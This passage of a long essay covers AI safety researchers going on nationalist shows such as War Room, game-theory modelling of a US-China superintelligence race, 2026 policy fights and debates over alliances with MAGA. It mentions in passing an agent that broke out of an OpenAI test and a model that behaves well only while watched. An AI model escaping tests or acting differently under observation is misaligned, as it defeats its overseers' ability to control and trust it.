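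A 2026 commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, written for conservatives, reaches a similar conclusion through a comparison with the Vietnam War. American leaders fought that war partly because of the domino theory, which held that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors would follow. Years later, a former Vietnamese foreign minister told Robert McNamara, the former US defense secretary, that the theory was wrong because Vietnam had resisted China for a thousand years. The commentary argues that Americans are making a similar mistake now by assuming that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it.

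But a government that fears losing control can still fail to notice that it is about to lose it. Officials in Washington or Beijing could persuade themselves, as Tegmark says the heads of AI companies have, that they alone could build superintelligence safely. The two races also use the same chips, the same data centers and much of the same research. An agent that writes excellent software is a valuable tool that may also help write its own successor. America could therefore compete hard in the race Tegmark approves of and end up far along in the race to superintelligence, and Beijing would have trouble telling which one America was pursuing.

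### Miller's cliff

Geoffrey Miller addressed the objection about China near the end of his NatCon talk. He said the United States and China are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain toward world domination. He argued that an American superintelligence would ruin everything Americans value, and that Xi Jinping might be persuaded that a Chinese one would take all power from the Communist Party. Once both sides understood this, Miller said, they could "easily coordinate" on stopping, and neither would be tempted to cheat because secretly building a superintelligence would be suicide.

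An invented example with arbitrary numbers can test this claim. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −5, a catastrophe is worth −100, and both countries get 0 if both stop. Building carries a risk *p* of a catastrophe that hits everyone, and this risk is the same whether one country builds or both do. If both build, they are equally likely to win the race.

If the rival stops, a country that builds can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Stopping would give it 0, so building is better only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

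If the rival builds, a country that stops can expect −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −5 − 95*p*. Without a catastrophe, a country that joins the race has an even chance of 10 or −5, which averages 2.5, so it can expect 2.5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 2.5 − 102.5*p*. Joining is better by 7.5(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

The table gives the results at four levels of risk. Stopping is the better choice for a country only if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is at least the figure in the last column.

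| Risk of catastrophe | Build while the rival stops | Both build | Stop while the rival builds | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −2.6 | −9.8 | No level is enough |
| 10% | −1 | −7.8 | −14.5 | 87% |
| 20% | −12 | −18 | −24 | 33% |
| 50% | −45 | −48.8 | −52.5 | 8% |

At a risk of 20 percent, Miller is right about temptation. A country whose rival has stopped has no reason to cheat, because it would get −12 by building and 0 by stopping. But if the rival is building, the country gets −18 by racing and −24 by standing aside, so it races. The outcomes in which both stop or both race are therefore stable, because neither country would gain by changing course alone. Two governments could both recognize the danger and still race because each expects the other to. Trust and verification decide which outcome they get, and Miller overlooks both in saying "easily."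 Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff," but treated distrust as the main obstacle.

The more dangerous a listener thinks superintelligence is, the less that listener has to trust Beijing. For a listener whose p(doom) is 20 percent, a one-in-three chance that China will stop is enough to justify an agreement. At 50 percent, which is Liron Shapira's p(doom), an 8 percent chance is enough. Miller spent little time on extinction at NatCon because people shrug it off, but his argument about China depends on their taking it seriously.

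His claim fails if the risk is 5 percent, because each country would then gain by cheating on the other, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Below about 2.4 percent, even an open race has a better expected result than a halt. The example also assumes that both governments estimate the risk alike. If Washington put it at 20 percent and Beijing at 3 percent, Beijing would be tempted to cheat and Washington would be right to suspect it.

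Many nationalists would also say that −5 is far too mild for losing to China. Suppose it is −50, half as bad as the catastrophe. At a risk of 20 percent, cheating on a rival that has stopped is still worse than stopping too, but the confidence that China will stop needed to justify stopping rises from one in three to two in three. Someone who fears Chinese domination can therefore accept Miller's reasoning and still demand much better proof that China is complying.

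### Bannon's quarantine

Bannon would prefer not to rely on Beijing's promises at all. At the same NatCon where Miller spoke, he urged the United States to "hard decouple starting tomorrow morning," Stepman (2025) reported in *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It 'Existential' Threat*. He called Beijing the greatest external threat to America's existence and wanted to send hundreds of thousands of Chinese students home, because the Chinese Communist Party needs technical expertise to succeed.

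A year later Bannon applied this policy to AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, the September 2026 event in Washington that Tegmark's institute organized. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, agreed with Sanders about the companies' power but not about China. He called for a "quarantine" of the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, with no legal chips, no black-market chips and no stolen technology.

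Bannon became more insistent that autumn because of a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November after reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Bannon texted Axios that Huang was an "Agent of Influence" for the party and that it was time to cut off all the chips (Curi, 2026, *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace*). On *War Room* on 2 December, he broke away from live coverage of Trump showing visitors a White House museum to return to the subject. He called Huang an "arms dealer" and chips a "second kind of nuclear weapon" (Austin, 2026, *Steve Bannon Angrily Dumps Out of Trump’s White House Tour*). He also told viewers that Wall Street had used their pension money to make China an industrial giant.

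A quarantine that worked would make trust unnecessary, because China could not build a superintelligence whatever it had promised. But it would not stop American companies from building one. In the example, that outcome is worth −12 at a risk of 20 percent. Bannon can reply that he also wants limits at home and has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Together, the two policies would bring the result to 0 as long as the quarantine held, but his own complaints about smuggled chips and stolen technology are a reason to doubt that it would hold.

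His comparison with nuclear weapons could support either a quarantine or an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States tried to keep the bomb from countries that lacked it, but signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, which already had it. Which precedent applies to China depends on how close it is to building the dangerous system itself.

### Deals with a rival that might cheat

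In 2026, several people argued to American conservatives for an agreement with China, but there is little record of the guests themselves discussing China on nationalist shows that year. Before Xi's September visit to Washington, the Washington Examiner op-ed *Tech insiders are building bunkers* appealed to Trump's pride as a dealmaker and urged him to end a competition that makes losing control of AI more likely. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst, said in July that a treaty was "going to have to be on the table," according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. That remark may count for more with nationalists than the same words from Soares, because Harris is known as a hawk on China.

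The Cold War precedent for arms control can sound different in Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a column from May, describes a recent conversation there in which the columnist remarked that the Americans and Soviets had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The counterpart seems to share American nationalists' suspicion that arms control is a trick by the other side.

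The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In its view, American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. It cites Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements.

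The objection that China would cheat is a serious one against a treaty that restricts useful AI, because a country that cheated would gain better tools. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, if the Chinese Communist Party believes a secret superintelligence would overthrow it. Under either agreement, inspectors would have to look for hidden data centers, which is one reason MIRI wants governments to track the hardware. A guest could tell nationalists that the agreement wouldn't require trusting Beijing if Americans could count the chips.

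Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes using the kind of economic pressure Bannon favors to get the kind of agreement Sanders wants. Salib thinks China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore threaten to throttle trade unless Beijing agrees to limits on both countries. The proposal lets a nationalist support an agreement while staying tough on China. But the threat works only if Washington would hold back the punishment in exchange for a deal. Bannon wants the chips cut off now, and he named nothing Beijing could do to end the quarantine.

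Trump has gone further toward Beijing than Bannon would, though not very far. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and the Chinese version calls it an AI dialogue (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In November he and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how.

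None of this comes close to a halt. Before the September visit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. Still, guests can cite the talks, and a listener who supports Trump can no longer assume that any agreement with Xi about AI is disloyal.

### Would stopping at home be enough?

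In an online argument over Miller's NatCon talk, one critic doubted that nationalists could ever be useful allies on the international part of the problem. A worldwide halt would probably require governments to jointly control computing power, but some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations. The critic could not imagine them campaigning for global limits on computing alongside China.

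Another participant replied that allies do not have to agree about everything. Nationalists would only need to support a halt at home, for any reason, while others worked on the rest.

The reply convincingly describes an American coalition. Congress can restrict American companies without China's consent, and Bannon and Sanders can campaign for that together while disagreeing about Xi. But in the example, a country that stops while its rival builds does worse than one that races, at any risk short of certainty. Listeners who agree to stop at home will soon ask who will stop China, and Bannon already has an answer that doesn't require an agreement.

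Nationalists could also block an international agreement without campaigning against it. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a few dozen senators could defeat one by withholding their support. Guests who want a worldwide halt therefore need nationalists to at least tolerate verification. That would probably include letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers, because China is unlikely to admit American inspectors to its own otherwise.

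## What came of the appearances?

After Max Tegmark's interview on *War Room* in October 2025, his institute and Bannon's circle stayed in touch. Within five months Bannon had signed a second document from the institute, and Joe Allen had left the show to help start a campaign group. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies asked the president for much the same rule that Tegmark had proposed on air, and in September Bannon spoke at the institute's event in Washington. Some of the contacts began before the guests went on air, and the public had many other reasons to turn against AI that year, so the broadcasts can't be credited with all of this.

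### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a New Orleans Marriott for a conference so secret that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), which reposts the opening of The Verge's story, describes church leaders and conservative academics seated beside union representatives. The attendees also included MAGA commentators and people who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

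Tegmark had invited them. According to AIChief, a website that summarized The Verge's report, Allen was among the guests and had attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. The date of that meeting is unclear, so it may have come before Tegmark's *War Room* interview. Tegmark was also courting people outside the right. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, said she and her colleagues had spent months talking to him. She could not go to New Orleans but helped draft the resulting document.

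The Future of Life Institute published that document on 4 March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles under five headings. The clause on superintelligence repeats the statement that Bannon and Beck had signed in October, with the same two conditions for lifting a prohibition. Other clauses call for an off-switch and rule out systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist shutdown. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless it is obvious that people could control them. This requirement would cover an agent like the one that broke out of OpenAI's test in July.

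Only seven of the 33 principles come under "Keeping Humans in Charge." Most of the rest concern monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, privacy, and who is liable when AI does harm. The word "extinction" does not appear. The preamble warns instead of a "race to replace" people at work and at home, and of an influential fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity. Allen had been giving the second warning on *War Room* since 2021.

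*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists Bannon and Beck among the endorsers, along with Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The website later gave totals of 908 people and 313 organizations. The people include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft. Since both he and Bannon could sign the text, it must leave a good deal open to interpretation. The AFL-CIO's technology institute supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about workers' rights.

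Bannon and Beck gave the declaration no support on superintelligence beyond what they had already given. It was valuable to the institute because it brought in churches and unions with their own members. Five days later, the institute announced that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This was a real result with a conservative government, though it had little to do with the argument about extinction.

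### Humans First

Allen left *War Room* to help start a campaign group called Humans First. He was using that phrase to sum up his beliefs by May 2025, and he says his talks with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also began before Tegmark appeared on Bannon's show. In January 2026, CAIS managing director Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked there on special projects, incorporated Humans First in California. Transformer cites NBC's report that CAIS incubated the group and gave it an initial loan to be repaid from donations. Amy Kremer, the Tea Party veteran who now chairs the group, said in the summer that it had not yet repaid the loan and declined to give the amount.

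The group was officially nonpartisan at first. Kremer organized conservatives, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive, organized the left. Its first social media post, at the end of February, shared a TIME feature on opposition to AI that profiled Allen. The group launched publicly in March and had held nine town halls by the end of the month, the first four in Florida. When Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*, Bannon told viewers that he had spent months working behind the scenes with "major players" in the industry.

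The Florida campaign was about DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to have a parent's permission for an account with a chatbot companion. The state senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the house, Daniel Perez, refused to hold a vote, and Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

The New York meeting was very different. Spitfire News counted more than fifty people in a church on the Upper West Side, some wearing merchandise for the city's socialist mayor. All three organizers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, and Allen sat silently in a back corner. The organizers called for politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI," which they defined as 11 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, and anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. They also told the audience that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.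 One man had come because he had read the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is the only person at any of these events who is on record as having come because of the extinction argument.

A month after the New York meeting, the alliance was over. Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy," with Kremer in charge. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that left and right use different vocabularies and work in completely different ways. In Transformer's view, accusations from the right that the group was a front also played a significant part in the split. McCoy helped set up a separate organization for the left and then departed.

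Allen left the group too, because he had wanted a movement that belonged to neither party. He had done the most to bring safety researchers onto *War Room*, and had quit the show to build the group. He granted that a nonpartisan movement might be a pipe dream, but said he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe." He kept campaigning on his own. In Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he argues with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, about what AI is doing to children, schools and relationships.

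Under Kremer, Humans First turned to protesting data centers. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for rallies on 18 July in at least 13 places across five states. Transformer's reporter went to one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They were Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Those interviewed seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organizer learned only on the day of the rally that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally.

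The protesters wanted data center construction stopped, but the national group, Humans First, does not ask for that. In *Big Tech is building in your backyard*, Humans First describes itself as "pro-innovation," opposes a national moratorium, and objects to secret deals and nondisclosure agreements. A ban on new data centers would at least slow the growth of the computing power that superintelligence is likely to need, whereas a company can satisfy a demand for openness by publishing its plans and then build the same data center.

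By October the group had moved closer to Bannon's views on China and immigration. Its "America First AI Policy" platform proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

### The May letter and what the White House did

In its letter to Trump, Humans First asked for something much closer to the safety movement's program. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* says the group sent the letter on Friday, 15 May, and it became public the following Monday. According to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), more than 30 of the signers were pastors, so about half of these "Trump allies" were clergy rather than political operatives.

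The letter compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before companies deploy dangerous models. Tegmark had made nearly the same demand on *War Room*, comparing AI to drugs, but for different reasons. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* quotes the letter as warning of bioweapons, break-ins to critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. These are mostly ways people might misuse AI. A testing agency set up to look for them might miss a system that behaves well only because someone is watching.

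Trump was already thinking about vetting when the letter arrived. In its first line, which The New Republic quotes, the signers thank him for considering an executive order on the subject. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* noted that he had also talked with Xi about guardrails the week before. The signers were taking a side in an argument that others had already started inside the White House.

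Their side then suffered a defeat when Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity, planned for 21 May in the Oval Office with technology executives present. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet a few last-minute calls were enough to stop it. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly argued against it, according to Democracy Now! Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

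Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Two officials told WIRED that senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. The main change was that companies would give the government access to new models 30 days before release instead of 90. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's latest victory.

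On 15 September Bannon and Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, the institute's event in Washington. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to ban the development of superintelligence. Bannon also demanded tougher restrictions, but the two disagreed about China, and Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged their proposals to be far apart. Bannon has twice signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so on paper he and Sanders agree about that. Whether he would press Republican lawmakers to vote for Sanders's bill is a better test of his commitment than his speaking at the same event.

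Two weeks later Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the signers' description of the terms in its headline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

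| Date in 2026 | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Letter from Trump allies | Mandatory testing and government approval before deployment |
| 21 May | Draft executive order, which Trump declined to sign | Voluntary access for the government 90 days before release |
| 2 June | Executive order as signed | Voluntary access 30 days before release |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight |

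Nothing in the table after the first row is mandatory, but the White House had changed its approach since January. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more custodial approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation complained that his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

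Anthropic's announcement of its hacking model Mythos in April is a more obvious cause of this than the populist right, though the populist right may also have helped. The order Trump nearly signed in May dealt with cybersecurity, and a government that learns of a model like Mythos has its own reasons to want to see the next one early. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) reports that by September even the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Pressure on the president therefore no longer came only from people like Bannon.

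The best evidence that *War Room* can affect AI policy is still the fight of summer 2025, when Mike Davis used the program to oppose the ban on state AI laws and the Senate removed the ban. A few worried senators are enough to block a measure, but mandatory approval of AI models would require Congress or the president to act against companies that can reach Trump by telephone. The victory over the ban was also incomplete. In December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that the administration was turning to executive action after Congress had twice rejected the idea, even though this risked angering the MAGA base.

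### What can be credited to the broadcasts

Bannon and Beck had both signed the October statement before they interviewed Tegmark about it, so their support is weak evidence that these guests were persuasive. Kremer's support is also weak evidence, because she says she took up the issue out of concern over children manipulated by chatbots and adults whom AI had helped to commit crimes or take their own lives. Private meetings seem to have had more influence than the interviews. CAIS found Allen when he was already looking for a movement, and Brendan Steinhauser knew Kremer from the Tea Party.

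The broadcasts may have mattered more to listeners than to hosts, and conservative opinion is hostile to AI. The Institute for Family Studies found that 82 percent of Americans and 90 percent of Trump voters support mandatory safety testing, according to The Daily Signal's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (2026). The institute was not a neutral pollster, since it had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, but other polls had similar results. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that more Americans expected AI to be bad for society than good, and that majorities in both parties wanted the government to regulate it. In *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, Hadas Gold's CNN profile of Allen, Jeff Gottfried of Pew said Americans were becoming more negative about AI.

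In a 2025 Pew poll, however, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and presumably few Democrats watch Bannon. If nationalist shows were the main source of the concern, it should be much more common among Republicans. Something that reaches both parties is a likelier cause, and there were several candidates in 2026. Electricity bills rose near data centers, families sued over what chatbots had told their relatives, and Meta sent layoff notices to about 8,000 workers as it turned to AI. A February Economist/YouGov survey cited by The Nation (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to cost jobs. The Future of Life Institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, far more exposure than a segment on *War Room* could provide.

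Another reason for doubt is the Seismic Foundation's finding, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. Extinction is the one worry that set these guests apart from most other critics of AI, so their influence should be easiest to see there. But the finding covers the whole public, so a few hundred thousand converts among Bannon's viewers would barely change it. People can also want the government to prevent a danger that they rank last.

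Voters often adopt their party leaders' views, but Republicans have not become noticeably fonder of AI than Democrats despite Trump's enthusiasm for it. Bannon and Beck may be part of the reason, because they showed that a loyal supporter can disagree with the president on this subject. Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, who calls herself "Trumpy," told CNN when Allen spoke at First Baptist Church in Dallas that she feared for jobs and wanted AI development to slow down, but her comments don't show whether a broadcast had changed her mind.

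The polls group people by party, not by what they watch. To measure the effect of the interviews, a researcher would have to survey regular listeners and similar conservatives who don't listen, before and after a guest appeared. It would be cheaper to play Tegmark's interview to some people chosen at random and an unrelated segment to the rest. That would measure whether the argument persuades people, but not how many heard it when it aired.

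Bannon told CNN that Trump's supporters distrust AI because "they have seen the facts," and he mentioned data centers, schools and jobs. If he is right, his audience would have turned against the companies even if no safety researcher had come on the show.

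## Should AI safety researchers accept these invitations?

People who fear superintelligence have argued since 2023 about whether to take their warning to nationalist hosts. That year a post on the forum LessWrong, *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck*, proposed that Eliezer Yudkowsky ask Beck for an interview. Beck had just devoted two hour-long segments to AI in a month and discussed human extinction without any sign of disbelief. He said he had tried to book people like Geoffrey Hinton, who declined for political reasons. One opponent of the proposal guessed that an appearance would do harm by making AI safety look like a right-wing cause. When another user asked in July 2025 whether that still seemed true, the opponent replied, "Nope! I think it's great now," and said they had since done the same thing.

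Others remained opposed. In September 2025, The Verge's report on NatCon started a long argument in the LessWrong comments under *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, and Geoffrey Miller joined in. Most of the argument was about an alliance with the populist right, which is a bigger step than an interview. A guest who talks to Bannon for ten minutes has promised him nothing, so whether his movement would be a reliable ally matters less than whether the appearance makes the show respectable or makes AI safety look partisan.

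### Allies and friends

One commenter asked, "Do we need to ally with these people?" Another said yes, because an ally is different from a friend. They pointed out that America fought beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and said that when someone earnestly offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand." The first commenter agreed.

The comparison is better than it first looks. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in 1941, so the wartime alliance depended on a common enemy and needed very little trust. But the alliance broke down soon after victory, and Eastern Europe suffered greatly. Anyone who uses this precedent has to accept that a useful ally may do great harm later.

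Miller argued mainly that national conservatives had substantial influence in Washington, and that conservative influencers who favored regulation, a pause or treaties were the best weapon against the people around Trump who despised AI safety. He also blamed the field for neglecting the right, saying that many people on the left assume MAGA supporters are too stupid to understand the subject and so never approach them. He doubted that Anthropic would hire an open MAGA supporter for its safety team, however competent, though he gave no evidence for this. A commenter, ChristianKl, pointed out that Miller already belonged to the AI safety community and was therefore unrepresentative of MAGA. Miller's comfort with the extinction argument does not show that other conservatives will accept it.

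*Making a conservative case for alignment* offers some evidence from outside Miller's circle. It reports that lawmakers were receptive to a safety research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that conservatives responded well to talk of national security and technological supremacy. But a government that wants supremacy may also want to build superintelligence first. Lawmakers who would fund safety research might still reject the ban that Nate Soares wants.

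One critic in the LessWrong thread questioned whether national conservatives had much power. The critic argued that the tech right and the foreign-policy hawks usually beat them, citing the American strikes on Iran and the fight over visas for skilled workers. In the critic's view, national conservatives could influence the outcome on issues that already divided other politicians, but they could not set Republican policy. The events of 2026 mostly support this view, since technology executives got Trump to drop the May order and every commitment that followed was voluntary. Still, that influence is enough to justify a ten-minute appearance.

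### What if Trump changes his mind?

The commenter dr_s argued hardest against an alliance, saying that loyalty to Trump drives the movement more than any fixed ideology and that this gives it "a single point of failure." If Trump decided that AI was good, dr_s argued, many of the new allies would disappear. Miller asked how many MAGA supporters dr_s had talked to about AI safety, and dr_s replied by citing the quotations in The Verge's article and the movement's behavior on other issues.

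This prediction has held up badly. Trump already supported the industry when dr_s made it, and had backed Stargate, an enormous data center project. The next May, he postponed an order, even though it was only voluntary, because he did not want to slow America down. Bannon kept demanding limits anyway, and Republican voters remained about as worried as Democrats. Trump could still test his supporters' loyalty more severely by making them choose between him and Bannon on AI. The allies who wrote to him in May avoided that choice by thanking him for considering their idea.

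dr_s also objected that many of the complaints at NatCon amounted to "the AI is bad because it does not agree with me politically." A company could fix that without making its systems any safer. Elon Musk's Grok was already an attempt at a less "woke" chatbot, and dr_s expected that Sam Altman would produce something similar if OpenAI's survival depended on it, and that most of the movement would then be satisfied with "MAGA AI."

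The objection is strong against Miller's complaint about liberal AI tutors but weak against Bannon, whose hostility to the industry did not fade even though Grok was available throughout. A chatbot with different politics also would not have addressed the worries about bioweapons and infrastructure attacks raised in the May letter.

### Complicity

dr_s saw reasons to refuse to work with MAGA beyond looking virtuous. The Trump administration was doing things that dr_s considered plainly illegal, and helping its supporters could mean sharing responsibility for those acts. But dr_s granted that survival matters more than liberal democracy, and thought an alliance would be distasteful mainly to people who did not consider AI catastrophe very likely.

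On that reasoning, the more likely a person thinks extinction is, the more complicity they should be willing to accept. But a high p(doom) can justify an interview only if the guest also thinks it will help reduce the danger, and there is little evidence of how much any of these interviews changed. An appearance may also harm people other than the guest. Brookings found *War Room* to be a leader in false and unsubstantiated statements, and a listener impressed by an MIT professor's visit may trust the show more about vaccines or elections.

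That cost is probably small for a single interview. Bannon's regular audience trusted him before Max Tegmark appeared on the show, and people who dislike the show rarely see who is on it. In the 2023 discussion about Beck, someone argued that liberals don't mind when authors promote books on conservative programs because liberals don't watch those programs. The cost grows when a researcher returns often, praises the host or appears with him at political events.

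### A party label

Opponents in 2023 feared that AI safety would become partisan. *Preventing AI safety politicization* describes the worst case, in which one party opposes every safety measure and there is little hope of long-term protection. One participant in the Beck discussion thought that a cause could never win over both parties. They argued that AI safety needs government action, which the left is better at securing, so support from the right would do more harm than good. Another participant replied that both parties wanted to contain China and that voters in both supported arming Ukraine.

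So far, guests who have gone on conservative shows seem to have stayed welcome on both the left and the right, though the fear of driving the left away was reasonable in 2023, when few politicians had a position on AI. Soares spoke to Joe Allen and The American Conservative in 2025, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Tegmark appeared on *Democracy Now!* after going on *War Room*, with no apparent trouble.

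Partisanship is more of a concern in Congress. The September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence came from Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat. Matrice Jacobine's post announcing the bill names no Republican sponsor, though others could join later. One forum commenter expects AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, because American politics sorts almost every prominent issue by party. The commenter would rather keep AI out of the headlines and pass bills quietly, which would be a reason to avoid *Democracy Now!* as much as *War Room*. But layoffs, data centers and AI models that can hack would have made AI prominent in 2026 even if every researcher had avoided the media.

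*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* explains how advocates might make partisanship worse. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, warns Congress, and between appearances posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for zoning. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it needs treaties, licensing and control of computing power. It objects to what it calls hobby politics, such as public opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East, because they reduce the whole movement's credibility with people who disagree.

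The essay's example is climate change. Saving the planet for children should have appealed to everyone, but fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars presenting it as a left-wing project. The remedies also resembled policies the left already wanted, and activists reinforced that impression by taking up other causes. AI advocates face similar opponents. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), a group of pro-industry political committees called Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million by that spring.

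The essay proposes three rules. Safety organizations should stay nonpartisan and make no endorsements, except perhaps on AI safety. People in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves. The movement should seek champions on both left and right, giving each side its own reason to care. Soares and Tegmark come close to following these rules. Miller gave conservatives their own reason to care when he talked about work and marriage, but his comparison of AI to immigrants brought in a second cause.

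One reader of the essay thought AI would probably kill everyone by first concentrating power in a dictatorship, which would then turn into something worse. That reader saw concentrated power as part of the danger rather than a separate cause, and wanted the movement to shift left to take it seriously. By the same reasoning, Bannon's attacks on oligarchs would also count as part of AI safety. The rule against taking up a second cause is therefore hard to apply until advocates agree on what AI safety includes.

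Another reader called the climate story too simple, noting that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favored climate action. The reader expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than right from left. That prediction fit September 2026, when Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies but disagreed about negotiating with Beijing.

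### Narrower ways to cooperate

Several people in these arguments favored limited cooperation over either an alliance or a boycott. In the LessWrong thread, the critic who doubted the nationalists' power could see the point of joining them on single campaigns, such as the one against the ban on state AI laws. Another commenter supported working with partisan groups on particular bills, as long as advocates kept repeating that the issue was bigger than party politics and were equally willing to work with the left. This commenter noted that opposition to chemical and biological weapons has mostly stayed out of party politics.

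Cooperating on single bills addresses dr_s's worry about betrayal, because the partners need to agree only until the vote. It also suits nationalist partners, who have shown they can help block a measure. It is poorly suited to a worldwide halt, which governments would have to enforce for many years and through changes in the ruling party.

dr_s preferred religious partners to MAGA. dr_s expected the Catholic Church to be fairly consistent, and thought Christian groups in the United States might be too if faith was their main motive. In practice, religious and MAGA partners overlapped. About half the signers of the May letter were pastors, and they reached the White House as Trump's allies. Religious groups may have firmer principles than a political movement, but those principles concern human dignity more than control of machines, so even a safe superintelligence could violate them if it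 did everyone's work.

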